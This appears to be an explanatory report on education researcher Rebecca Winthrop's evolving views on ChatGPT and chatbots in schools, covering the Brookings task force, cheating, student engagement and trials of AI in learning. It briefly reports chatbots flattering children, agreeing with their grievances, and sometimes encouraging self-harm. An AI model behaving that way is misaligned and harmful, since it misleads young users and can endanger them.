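# Rebecca Winthrop on ChatGPT in schools, 2023 to 2026

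## Who Rebecca Winthrop is and how her view of chatbots changed

Rebecca Winthrop is an American education researcher who directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, D.C. Before joining Brookings in June 2009, she spent 15 years working on schooling for displaced and migrant communities, according to her Brookings biography. As head of education at the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian aid group, she oversaw its education work in more than 20 countries affected by conflict. Much of her work at Brookings has been about "leapfrogging", the use of innovations to speed up progress in education, especially for the children schools serve worst. Her latest book, *The Disengaged Teen*, written with the journalist Jenny Anderson, describes how teenagers engage with school. She mentions one of the book's types,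 the "passenger" who does the bare minimum, in most of what she says about AI.

Winthrop became a regular commentator on chatbots in schools through a study her center began in 2024, almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her argument relies on a few terms, some of which she borrowed from others.

### The terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in answer to a request. In *How to Rein in the Bad of AI*, Winthrop (2026) contrasts it with Prodigy Math, a video game that kept her fourth-grade son busy while schools were closed during the pandemic. The game uses preprogrammed content, and players advance by getting a set number of problems right, whereas ChatGPT composes something new each time. Early models did this by predicting likely words, having been trained on nearly everything developers could collect from the internet. After "I would like coffee with",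 they would predict "cream" or "sugar" and almost never "blueberries". Such a program also converses like a person, mirrors a student's mood, and sometimes invents a historical figure or encourages self-harm. Winthrop writes that she would never have let her son spend those hours alone with ChatGPT. Most of her criticism is of general-purpose chatbots like it, which are built for any user and any task.

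Winthrop uses the term "cognitive offloading," which means handing mental work to a tool, because researchers do, but she thinks it fits children badly. In a March 2026 interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, she proposed "cognitive stunting" instead. An adult who has a chatbot draft a memo hands over work they already know how to do. A child who has one write an essay has not yet learned to gather evidence, see which side it favors and build a case from it, and so has no skill to hand over. The distinction is a good one, but unlike "offloading," which describes something a student does, "stunting" asserts a lasting injury and so needs evidence.

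In a premortem, a team planning a project imagines that it has failed by some future date and asks why. In the version that Brookings describes, members list possible causes, sort them into categories, and work backward to the present to decide which risks are gravest and what to do about them now. Starting from failure is useful partly because, as the task force behind the study argued in Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success*, people who share a goal overrate their chances, and doubters in an enthusiastic group keep quiet. Once everyone has agreed to suppose a failure, nobody can dismiss a worry as impossible. The task force also admitted weaknesses in the method: people tend to imagine future problems as copies of past ones, and governments may read the list of risks and do nothing. A premortem is also good for finding ways in which something could go wrong, but it does not show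 how likely they are. The task force needed other evidence to weigh risks against benefits, and it collected some from interviews and published research.

By 2026 Winthrop was dividing uses of AI into narrow and wide, terms she credits to Tristan Harris of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. Narrow use has a specific educational purpose, relies on vetted content and is part of sound teaching. For example, biology students might spend ten minutes of a lesson exploring a cell in virtual reality. Wide use is open-ended, unguided conversation with general-purpose chatbots or with AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend.

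The same underlying model can fall on either side of that line. OpenAI adapted a version of ChatGPT for schools together with Estonian education experts, and Winthrop counts it as narrow in Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026). The distinction is therefore useful to a teacher planning a lesson but harder for a school district to write into a rule. Winthrop separately distinguishes student-facing AI, which students use themselves, from the AI that teachers use for preparation and paperwork.

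### From 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, Brookings published *ChatGPT: Educational friend or foe?*, a friendly early commentary by Elias Blinkoff and Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, who had previously written with Winthrop about playful learning. That month, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks. Blinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek sided with a history teacher in the city who opposed the block. "Used in the right way," they wrote, ChatGPT could be "a friend to the classroom", much as the calculator had become a tool for mathematics. Hirsh-Pasek had given it an essay question from her honors psychology course and judged the answer worth a B- or a C+. She planned to have it write first drafts in class in the new term and let students learn to improve on them.

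That plan depended on students being able to do better than AI, which the two authors expected to be true only "for the moment". By May 2025, Winthrop was saying in interviews that AI could write essays and take school exams at least as well as students.

No statement by Winthrop about ChatGPT has surfaced from 2023. The selected publications in her September 2023 Brookings curriculum vitae include pieces from that year on parents' rights and on how families and schools can work together, but none on AI. The optimism of January 2023 should therefore be credited to Hirsh-Pasek and Blinkoff alone. Winthrop has since rejected the calculator comparison they relied on. When the Center for Humane Technology interviewer raised it, she replied that a calculator took over "one small slice of mathematics" and did not do a student's English homework, write code, or try to make a child feel guilty for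 ending a conversation.

The Center for Universal Education launched the Brookings Global Task Force on AI in Education in New York in September 2024, during the United Nations General Assembly meetings. Winthrop leads the task force, whose members came from governments, international bodies, teachers' organizations, philanthropy, business, and networks of students and families. On October 15, the center explained why it created the task force in Brookings' *The world needs a ‘premortem’ on generative AI* (2024). The essay uses the phrase "we at the Center for Universal Education" and is best read as the position of the institution Winthrop directs rather than as a personal statement.

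The essay opens with the iPhone, which Apple introduced in 2007. The phone gave students a cheaper route to the internet than a laptop and made multimedia learning more accessible to those with disabilities. Some parents and teachers worried about distraction, but their concerns got little attention amid the excitement. Years later, the center wrote, teachers were struggling to hold students' attention, and public discussion in much of the world had turned to the harm phones do. The essay also cites Thomas Edison, who predicted that electricity would free women from housework but did not foresee that electrified homes would bring new chores, such as vacuuming. The center concluded that educators should look for the harm in generative AI at once, without "waiting five to ten years" to discover it.

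This is a persuasive argument for looking at chatbots early, but it isn't evidence that they will do the damage the center attributes to phones, and in 2024 the center did not claim that they would. The center gave the task force two questions. The first was how generative AI might harm the way children learn and develop, from their earliest years to the end of secondary school. The second was what people can do differently today, knowing those risks, to make use of the opportunities. Because the task force would consider the opportunities only after listing the dangers, it was always likely to say more about harm than if it had begun by asking what the technology was good for.

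The same essay raises the question of which tasks must stay human, which Winthrop has often returned to since. It uses teachers' work as an example. AI tools can plan lessons, adjust them for students at different levels, and grade the results, which may save teachers hours of work. But teachers also find out what their students have misunderstood by grading their essays. The center asked at what point saving time with AI leaves teachers knowing their students less well, and it asked a parallel question about children's own learning, but it didn't answer either question.

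In *We Have to Really Rethink the Purpose of Education*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show released on May 13, 2025, Winthrop said that phones and social media had been an uncontrolled experiment on children, and that "We cannot take a wait-and-see approach again." Her first piece of advice to schools was to leave generative AI alone unless they knew exactly what they wanted it for. She had met a group working on student well-being that proposed an app for parents to use at the dinner table to ask their children how they were feeling, an idea she called crazy. She was enjoying generative AI herself, but she had had decades to learn to do hard things, and she feared that it would make a "frictionless world" for young people whose brains were still developing. Still, she wanted teachers to try the technology first, favored teaching older students how it works, and saw real promise in tools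 for children with dyslexia, which her son has.

By the autumn she was weighing the task force's evidence. FutureEd's *The Impact of AI on Student Motivation* quotes an interview in which she said she was "in the throes of looking at the data" and could see "just a narrow path" for generative AI to improve schools. The interview first ran on Jeff Young's podcast Learning Curve, most likely on September 16, 2025, and Jeff Selingo and Michael Horn rebroadcast it on October 21.

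On December 5, 2025, in Brookings' *Are students and workers ready for AI?*, Winthrop compared the current moment with AI to the arrival of the car, before there were seat belts, speed limits or driver's licenses. "We shouldn't just let kids use it until we know it's safe," she said. She was referring mainly to AI companions, and she agreed with the advocacy group Common Sense Media that nobody under 18 should use them for now.

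In January 2026 the task force published *A new direction for students in an AI world*, by Burns, Winthrop, Luther, Venetis and Karim. Winthrop summed up its conclusion for the journalist Kara Swisher in *Do AI’s risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools?* (2026), saying, "The risks are overshadowing the benefits." On September 8, after New York City and Los Angeles adopted year-long moratoriums on student use of AI, she wrote for Brookings, "I believe the current slowdown is warranted."

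### Changes of mind and changes of emphasis

Winthrop's own statements cover only the sixteen months from May 2025 to September 2026, and she was already telling schools to hold back at the start of that period. The enthusiasm was other people's, so the dates don't support reading the path from "a friend to the classroom" to a moratorium as her change of mind.

She still sees benefits in the technology. At the launch of the January report, after the verdict against the current direction, she returned to the "narrow path" of autumn 2025. The cases that impress her have also stayed much the same. She discussed with Klein an after-school AI tutor for English in Nigeria, and tablets that work offline in Malawian classrooms where one teacher may have 80 to 100 children. At the January launch she praised a nonprofit that uses generative AI to help Afghan academics abroad make short lessons, which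 girls barred from secondary school receive on their phones. These are leapfrogging cases, close to the work she did before ChatGPT. The technology helps most where the alternative is a very crowded classroom or no school at all. Most of her warnings are about students in a different position, such as an American teenager with a laptop and an essay due.

So with her January verdict, Winthrop seems mainly to have answered a question that she and her center had left open. The verdict was about where schools and companies were heading, and she said in the same conversation that they could still change direction. Her tone did harden. In May 2025 she wanted schools to have a real problem for AI to solve, and by December she wanted proof that it was safe before children used it. But she had already told Klein that the large AI companies' products were not designed for children and that governments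 should regulate them. In December she expressed the same worry more strongly and took a firmer line on AI companions.

Winthrop does seem to have changed her mind about bans. In May 2025 she described "ban it, block it" as the first reaction to generative AI and had little confidence that it would work. "Kids will find a way," she said, and she thought the remedy was to change the teaching. She also thought bans could widen inequality, since a child with no AI at school or at home would fall behind a classmate with every tool at home. As late as January 2026, she told Swisher that parents' growing distrust was "the momentum that's gonna get to bans", which better rules and products might still head off. Eight months later she was defending the moratoriums, with parents' distrust as one of her reasons. She even views the first bans more favorably in her Fall 2026 essay, saying they "bought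 time" for teachers and administrators to learn about the technology.

This may be less of a turn than it looks. The measures she supports leave teachers free to use AI and exempt some students, including those who need assistive technology, and in March she had already praised a superintendent whose motto was "go slow to go fast". A pause with exceptions is also milder than the blanket blocks of 2023. Still, the worry about children who have no AI at home applies to a moratorium as much as to a ban, and she did not return to it in September when she answered critics who fear for innovation and for students' readiness for the future.

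## Cheating, assessment and what schoolwork is for

Introducing Winthrop on The Ezra Klein Show in May 2025, Ezra Klein called AI "the most ingenious cheating technology ever devised", but he thought the deeper question was what schools should teach. Winthrop likewise says little about dishonesty and much more about what the student misses. Schools assign essays, she told Klein, to train students to put evidence in order and reason in steps, and the essay itself is of little use once the teacher has read it. She told the Center for Humane Technology that students learn these "hugely difficult skills" through practice, which they lose when they use a chatbot.

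If that is right, the rules about cheating are a poor guide to what harms students. Students who have a chatbot write their essays miss the practice even if their teacher allows it, and students lose very little when they break the rules on a worksheet they could easily have done themselves. Some students the task force interviewed said they used AI only for busywork on material they already knew. Others had begun to worry that they could no longer start any homework without it.

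Students also described how they avoid getting caught. Some have AI write an essay and then run it through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites the text so that it looks less machine-written. One student, whose school gives every student a laptop, kept the assignment on one half of the screen and ChatGPT on the other, and copied from ChatGPT into the assignment.

### The four modes of engagement

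Whether students let AI do their practice for them depends partly on why they are doing the assignment. In *The Disengaged Teen*, Winthrop and Jenny Anderson describe four modes in which students engage with school. In passenger mode, students come to school but coast, having "dropped out of learning", as Winthrop put it on PBS. In achiever mode, they work hard for top marks and tie their self-worth to the result. In resister mode, they skip class, act out or ignore homework, often because they feel inadequate. In explorer mode, they follow their curiosity and keep going when the work gets difficult. Brookings' tip sheet for parents, *How to tell if your kids are excited about learning* (2026), adds that children move between the modes, so "passenger" describes how a student behaves in a particular class or year, not a type of child.

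A chatbot is most useful to a student in passenger mode, who is looking for what Winthrop calls "the shortest way out". She therefore expects little from the study modes that AI companies have added, which coach students instead of giving them answers. She compares these modes to broccoli, because students can still turn to a normal chatbot that will give all the answers. A student in achiever mode wants the grade, and a chatbot can supply that too. Winthrop describes these students as fragile learners who avoid anything new in case it lowers their marks. She has said less about resisters. A chatbot might help a student who is silently stuck, but it could also hide the problem from a teacher by doing homework that the student would otherwise not have handed in. She says explorers need not worry much about generative AI, because they are there to figure something out.

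Suppose a tenth-grade history teacher asks for 1,000 words on whether the New Deal ended the Great Depression. A student in passenger mode pastes the question into ChatGPT, changes some of the wording and hands in the result. This takes him ten minutes, and he never has to decide whether the unemployment figures support the answer. A student in explorer mode looks at those figures, sees that unemployment was still high in the late 1930s, and becomes more interested in whom the New Deal helped. Winthrop said on WBUR's *How to redesign schools for the AI age*, a September 2025 radio discussion, that a student in this mode tells the teacher she disagrees with the question and asks to write on a different one. Students in achiever mode told Winthrop that they have the same thought but keep quiet for fear of a bad grade. The explorer may also use AI, perhaps to explain a textbook paragraph she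 has read twice without understanding, which Winthrop recommends. But she weighs the evidence herself. Both essays might get a B+, so the grade would not show the teacher which student had practiced weighing evidence.

According to Wayfinder's *Rebecca Winthrop on Student Engagement and AI in Education*, the four modes come from three years of work with Transcend, a nonprofit, during which Winthrop and Anderson ran large national surveys and followed 100 students across the United States. Fewer than 4% of middle and high school students said they were regularly in explorer mode at school. About 75% of third graders said they loved school, compared with 25% of tenth graders. Winthrop blames schools for this drop. She told WBUR that students can get into explorer mode within a week or a month if they have a chance to use what they are learning. Schools may be to blame, but the drop alone doesn't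 show it, because teenagers lose enthusiasm for many things that adults organize for them.

Winthrop and Anderson also set out to learn why children dislike school, not how they use AI. Winthrop's claim that students in passenger mode are the ones who hand their essays over to chatbots is plausible and fits what students told the task force, but she has not given figures for chatbot use by mode. She also gave no figure when she told the Center for Humane Technology that most students are in passenger mode. In slides on the January 2026 report, Brookings lists "expanding passenger mode" under the risks to students' cognitive development. This is a prediction about how chatbots will affect students, and the surveys behind the book can't test it.

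### Trust between teachers and students

Of the risks the task force found, Winthrop worries most about the loss of trust between students and teachers. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she said that 50% of teachers don't trust that the work students hand in is their own. A teacher who doesn't know whose mistakes she is reading can't tell what the student has failed to understand. According to Winthrop, 50% of students also don't trust their teachers, and suspect them of secretly using AI to plan lessons and grade assignments. If a teacher uses AI to comment on drafts because she would never have had time to do it herself, students may still take it as a sign that she doesn't care.

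Winthrop named no survey for either figure, and the task force's own interviews produced a lower number for a different question. Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education* reports that 16% of teachers in those interviews called the erosion of trust a significant concern. The task force interviewed 117 teachers, so that is about 19 people. A teacher can doubt a student's homework without considering the problem a major concern, so the lower number doesn't necessarily contradict Winthrop's figures. Still, 16% is weak support for treating lost trust as the gravest danger, and Winthrop presents that ranking as her own judgment.

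In some of her examples, people trust a chatbot over a teacher. Parents run their child's assignment through ChatGPT, get a higher grade, and complain to the school. A university professor told her about a student who insisted that the professor was wrong because ChatGPT had given a different answer.

Software that claims to detect AI writing makes things worse. Winthrop said that it falsely accuses students of cheating, too often those who are neurodivergent, have learning disabilities, or are not native English speakers. She didn't cite a study for this in the interview. If she is right, a school that relies on detectors to restore trust will direct suspicion at students who already find writing harder than their classmates do, and a student who did write the essay has no easy way to prove it.

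### Whether chatbots increased cheating

Some researchers think schools are blaming chatbots for an old problem. Eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Spector (2023) interviewed two Stanford education scholars, Victor Lee and Denise Pope, for *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* Pope co-founded Challenge Success, a school reform nonprofit that had surveyed students for more than 15 years. For years before ChatGPT, 60 to 70% of the students surveyed reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month. In the 2023 surveys, that share was unchanged or slightly lower.

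The students' answers are more believable because the surveys are anonymous and the questions are about particular acts, such as copying material word for word or looking at someone else's test answer, instead of "Do you cheat?" Many students said a chatbot should be acceptable for explaining a concept or suggesting ideas, but the vast majority said it should never write a whole paper.

This finding describes ChatGPT's first year. Lee warned at the time that the pattern might change as students got used to the technology, and no later figure from the same surveys has turned up. The nearest recent evidence is a nationally representative Common Sense Media survey, which Fowler reported in fall 2026 in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*. In that survey, 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63% said they used it to get answers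 instead of working them out themselves, or about 44% of the whole age group. Teenagers could choose more than one description of their use, and 35% said they fix or improve an AI answer with what they already know.

These numbers can't extend the 2023 series, because getting an answer from AI is not always cheating. That depends on what the teacher allows, which students may not know. Getting Down to Facts' *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools* reports that many California schools and districts still have no formal AI policy. So it is unclear whether more students cheat now than in 2022. The Common Sense Media survey measures something closer to Winthrop's concern, since a student who takes the answer from AI has skipped the work even if the teacher allows it.

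Flat cheating rates would not rebut Winthrop's argument even if they had lasted until today. The Challenge Success figure counts students who cheated at least once in a month, so a student who copied a friend's worksheet in 2022 counts the same as one who has a chatbot write every essay in 2026. Students could therefore skip much more practice without changing the figure.

The rates count against the cruder claim that chatbots turned honest students into cheats. They also complicate Winthrop's position. If most students were already cheating before ChatGPT, some of them were already missing practice, and chatbots are responsible only for any additional practice they miss, which nobody in this debate has measured.

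Pope and Winthrop largely agree on why students cheat. Pope's reasons include assignments that feel like busywork, too much homework, material that students can't get help with, and pressure to get good grades. These would fit easily into a description of passengers, resisters and achievers. Brookings' commentary on the task force's findings, *AI's future for students is in our hands*, similarly attributes cognitive offloading partly to the habit of completing assignments for grades. Pope concluded that helping students feel engaged and valued would probably work better than a hard line on AI.

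### Assignments and exams

Winthrop suggests that teachers find out what a chatbot can do by forming a small AI council of students, showing them assignments in advance and asking how they would get around the work. "If you can hack it with AI, do not assign it," she told the Center for Humane Technology. For now she favors oral presentations and in-class exams, taken without a chatbot open on the screen. Handwritten answers are another option, though she noted that schools have stopped teaching handwriting. She would think twice about giving every child a laptop in elementary school, and possibly in middle school.

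Taken literally, Winthrop's rule would abolish the take-home essay, because she says AI already writes essays at least as well as students do. But the essay is also her main example of practice worth protecting. Students can write a page or two in class, but a long research paper takes weeks of reading and revision, and a teacher who moves that work into lessons has to drop something else. Winthrop did not say in the interview what to drop. Timed, handwritten exams may also be hardest on students with dyslexia and those still learning English, who are among the students she says detection software already misjudges.

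In the January 2026 Brookings report, Winthrop and her co-authors recommend a more flexible approach, with teaching that is "AI-aware, AI-assisted, and, when necessary, AI-resistant". Teachers would sort tasks into those where AI can support learning and those that need human dialogue, work with classmates or a student's own voice. A passage credited to a member of the expert panel includes drafting, generating ideas and revising among the tasks AI can support. Those examples are hard to reconcile with Winthrop's account of the essay, in which the point is to work out what to argue. A chatbot that asks a student questions about her draft might be fine, but one that writes the draft would leave her little to practice, and a teacher reading the finished essay would struggle to tell which kind of help she had used.

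The co-authors also consider one-off recall tests much less useful for building skills such as self-control and flexible thinking than debates, including ones where students switch sides midway, or tasks that students must plan and adapt as they go. This doesn't rule out Winthrop's in-class exams, since an exam can require an argument instead of a list of facts. Her favorite example of demanding work with AI is a public charter middle school in Hawaii, where students measure sea levels outdoors and then use an AI application to analyze their data. Linda Darling-Hammond of the Learning Policy Institute, who appeared with her on WBUR, suggested an exercise that needs less equipment, in which students ask AI a question, check its sources, and argue about what it got right and wrong.

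### The purpose of school

Winthrop thinks chatbots have exposed a problem with what schools ask students to do. On WBUR she said that achievement had taken over as the purpose of education, and that students mastered content mainly to pass tests so that schools could rank and sort them for college. AI can now produce much of the same work. She wants schools to recover an older purpose, which she traced to Horace Mann, the nineteenth-century campaigner for public schools. Mann argued that a new democracy needed citizens with a shared body of knowledge. Winthrop would still have students learn content, but they would use it to solve real problems together and think about what it means to be a good member of a family, neighborhood and country.

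The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, objected that knowledge matters more now, because a student who knows nothing about a subject can't judge AI's answers about it. Winthrop agreed. She said she had been "obsessed with skills" ten years earlier and was now obsessed with content. But she complained that students learn it for a test and then have no further use for it. A secondary school student described that experience to the task force as "memorize, recite, forget".

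Brookings has since applied the case for redesign to California. *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world*, published in November 2026, calls redesigning secondary schools essential to preparing students for AI. This is evidence of Brookings' position rather than Winthrop's own.

Winthrop and her co-authors acknowledge that little of this program is new and that reformers have promoted similar models of schooling "for decades, even centuries". She hopes that AI will be the "forcing mechanism" that finally brings them into the mainstream by making the old assignments pointless. Yet colleges and employers will still want to compare applicants, and they may return to timed exams if chatbots make take-home essays unreliable as a measure. Winthrop told WBUR that teachers are under pressure from policy, standards and anxious parents, and that the change she wants is not guaranteed.

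A freshman at an Ivy League university described the same pressure to Winthrop. The student was getting a C in a difficult class and was proud of it, because she was doing the work while her classmates used AI and got A's. But she wanted to go to graduate school, and she wasn't sure how much longer she could risk learning that way.

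## Whether chatbots weaken students' thinking

Winthrop's main argument against chatbots is that students lose practice when a chatbot does the tasks they find hard. If a student has a chatbot decide which side of an argument the evidence favors, for example, her next essay will be no easier, and she will turn to the chatbot sooner. Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology that AI used this way is a "cognitive surrogate", whereas a "cognitive partner" would help the student do her own thinking.

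In its commentary on the task force's findings, Brookings says the cycle continues because the student gets better grades for little work, which rewards her for using the chatbot again. She also learns fewer facts, so she is more likely to miss the chatbot's mistakes and accept them. Because she has rarely struggled with schoolwork, she becomes less willing to try. One student told the task force, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain," according to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026).

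A student who has a chatbot write her essays for a month may only fall a month behind, and she could catch up. The January 2026 report warns of a more serious harm, a decline in thinking that GBH likens to the kind associated with aging brains. Evidence that students learned less from one assignment supports the claim that they can fall behind, but not the warning of lasting decline.

### Calculators and flattery

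Winthrop rejects the comparison with calculators because they do much less than chatbots and "did not stop the learning process". She told the Center for Humane Technology that children may know basic arithmetic less well than they once did, but teachers still taught them to add and divide first. She thinks learning matters for creativity too, because people need knowledge in their heads before they can do anything original with it.

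The January report is less absolute. It describes calculators and keyboards as earlier cases of cognitive offloading, which AI has "turbocharged". This seems closer to the truth. As with arithmetic, children can learn a skill that a machine already has, provided they practice it without the machine first. Schools could arrange this by keeping calculators out of the lessons in which children learned arithmetic. Chatbots make it much harder to arrange, especially at home, because they can do the homework for nearly every subject.

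Winthrop also fears that flattery from chatbots will make students worse at learning, since students learn by hearing what they got wrong. If a child complains to a chatbot that her parents want her to wash the dishes, Winthrop told GBH, it will probably say that she is misunderstood, whereas a friend would point out that everyone washes dishes. A child who is used to constant agreement is shocked when a teacher criticizes her work.

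She presents this as a worry, and the closest experiment doesn't settle it. Chan and colleagues (2026) had 134 university students either discuss their social problems with an AI companion or write in a journal every day for two weeks. All the companions made students more confident in social situations. The one that affirmed them increased positive feelings the most, while one that asked empathetic questions reduced negative feelings the most and brought the broadest gains in social and emotional skills. The students were adults, and the trial measured mood and social skills, so it can't show how a 12-year-old would respond to a teacher's criticism after a year of flattery from a chatbot.

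### What the task force did and found

The task force took evidence from 505 people in 50 countries, mostly between January and September 2025. By Brookings' count, it interviewed more than 226 students, parents and educators, held focus groups with 71 experts, and consulted 232 other people. It also ran Delphi panels with 21 education leaders and AI specialists, who answered questions over several rounds to find out where they agreed. Those numbers add up to 550, so some people presumably took part more than once. The task force also reviewed more than 400 articles and studies.

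It found six kinds of benefit: access to education, time for teachers, learning outcomes, personalization, accessibility and assessment. These seem to come from narrow AI use. Teachers said that AI could rewrite a passage at the right level for a student learning a second language. One described a platform that marked a student's exam and then highlighted what she still needed to work on. In an interview with Vilcarino (2026), *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, Winthrop gave the example of children with aphasia, a disorder that impairs communication, who can now speak in class through a synthetic copy of their own voice.

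The task force also found six kinds of risk, which seem to come from wide AI use. They concern cognitive development, social and emotional development, trust, safety, dependence and inequality. It concluded that the risks currently overshadow the benefits, largely because the two "differ in nature". A student who has stopped trying, or who no longer trusts her teacher, can't gain much from even an excellent AI tutor. The risks can therefore cancel the benefits, but saving a teacher an hour doesn't restore a student's willingness to think.

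This reasoning is sound if the harms are common and severe, but interviews and focus groups can't show whether they are. Fortune (2026) quotes a teacher who told the task force, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems." She may be right about her students, but she can't know how they would reason if ChatGPT had never existed, and many of them also went through pandemic school closures and grew up with phones. To measure a net effect, researchers would need to compare similar students with and without chatbots, and they would need some way to weigh access to lessons for a girl in Afghanistan against an American teenager's missed practice. The task force's verdict is a judgment about harms that people had seen or expected.

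The Chinese edition of the report's summary, Brookings' *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), acknowledges that rigorous long-term evidence is scarce. It says the study therefore focused on the experience of children and the adults around them, and it presents the findings as a first look at the subject.

William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks the review of 400 studies did not make up for these limits. His review is the most serious published criticism of the report. According to the National Education Policy Center's summary, *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), Penuel praised the breadth of perspectives but found that the report does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type, so readers can come to different conclusions. He also complained that it makes 12 recommendations without making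 clear who should carry them out, and that it is reluctant to judge whether future benefits could outweigh the present risks.

The point about weighing evidence is the most damaging because the report's headline is a claim about which side weighs more. In her September 2026 essay for Brookings, Winthrop doesn't mention Penuel, but she concedes that the evidence on AI and learning "is still developing" and adds new evidence from Estonia.

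### Estonia's AI Leap

AI Leap is a national program to bring AI into Estonian secondary schools. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* planned a start in September 2025 with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. The program's adapted version of ChatGPT is meant to support students' reasoning rather than just give them answers.

Winthrop reported the first year's survey results in her September essay but did not say how many people responded. Teachers reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative work, and 44% said the tool had helped them move from delivering knowledge toward teaching critical thinking. But 73.4% agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Many students said they now took questions to AI before going to a teacher.

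Students also gave the app a net promoter score of minus 27.5. Companies usually calculate this score by asking customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product, then subtracting the percentage who answer 6 or below from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. Because a 6 counts against the product, a lukewarm class can produce a very negative score.

The score measures whether students like the app, which is a poor guide to whether they learn from it. Estonian students might dislike an app because it makes them work. In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026), 344 English students aged 14 and 15 studied a text with a chatbot, with traditional notes, or with both. Students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered least.

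The 73.4% figure seems closer to Winthrop's argument, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill. It is the share of teachers who agreed, and a teacher might agree after seeing a few such essays or a whole class of them. It also doesn't show whether the same students could have explained their work a year earlier. Showing a loss would require testing their reasoning at two points in time and comparing them with students who hadn't used the app.

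It is also unclear which AI the teachers had in mind. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the app became available to all students only in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used it each week, less than a fifth of the planned 20,000. Teachers may well have been describing work that students did with ordinary chatbots. Winthrop presents the result as a sign that even a well-designed narrow tool can have unintended consequences. It could equally mean that few students chose the tool, as she predicted when she compared study modes to broccoli.

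Better evidence should come from a randomized trial of the program. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month trial with roughly 20,000 students, part of a research collaboration with the University of Tartu and Stanford. Apolitical expected the trial's findings before the end of 2026.

### Experiments with and without AI

Other researchers have already run smaller trials. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of these, 42 studied AI tools for students, mostly at universities. The reviewers concluded that students seem to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently.

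Some of the studies support the middle step of Winthrop's argument, that less effort leads to less learning. Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

In the most telling study, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a math practice platform, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. On supervised tests of what they had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get 75% right,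 that would mean a drop to about 69%. The loss is modest, but it appeared across a large body of real schoolwork, and specifically on problems a chatbot could do. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may have changed for text problems at the same time.

The obvious remedy is a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers, but two trials of this had conflicting results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 Turkish high school students four 90-minute math sessions. Some used a standard GPT-4 chatbot, and others used a version that withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance. Students with the standard chatbot got better practice grades but then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI. The drop was smaller for students with the hint version.

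Cao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with 199 American college students who were learning principles for designing multimedia. When students submitted work, GPT-5 either immediately gave them the correct answer with an explanation or first offered encouragement and hints. The hints made students feel more independent and put in more mental effort, but the students who got immediate answers scored higher on the later test. Walker and colleagues give no effect size.

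One likely reason for the difference is that Cao's students received the answer as feedback on their own attempt, whereas Bastani's could ask for it before trying. That would fit Winthrop's argument, which is about skipping the attempt. But when Singh and colleagues (2026) made graduate students try a task before seeing AI hints, this brought no significant gain on a later test. The hints also differed, since teachers shaped those in Türkiye and GPT-5 wrote its own. Either way, Cao's result is a problem for the simplest version of the offloading argument, because effort doesn't guarantee learning and a clear explanation can teach more than struggling.

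The closest trial to Winthrop's own example, the essay, is by Contractor and Reyes (2026). They asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an analytical essay, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who mainly had AI draft the essay wrote better essays while they had access, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. Those who used it for explanations kept more of their gains. This fits Winthrop's distinction between a partner and a surrogate, but the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

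Results in schools also depend on the setting. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Gemini in pairs during math lessons, with goals set by their teachers. After eight weeks, their scores had risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than those of students in ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The use was narrow, and Winthrop expects AI to help most in places like Sierra Leone. In the United States, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a math platform for 6,997 middle school students. The tutor slowed their practice and did not improve their overall results on a later test.

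The evidence for narrow uses of AI is mixed in other areas too. Winthrop praises Stanford research on AI that advises human tutors. A trial that matches her description, with 900 tutors and 1,800 students, found that such advice helped students master more topics. She also told Vilcarino that AI's "real transformational benefit" lies in things like interactive virtual reality, but none of the 52 studies gave students a virtual reality headset.

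AI for teachers can also harm students. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave Turkish teachers a chatbot for lesson planning and other work, in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students. Their students became less motivated and less confident, though nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students of weaker teachers. Most teachers had accepted the chatbot's materials with little revision, so teachers may be offloading their thinking too.

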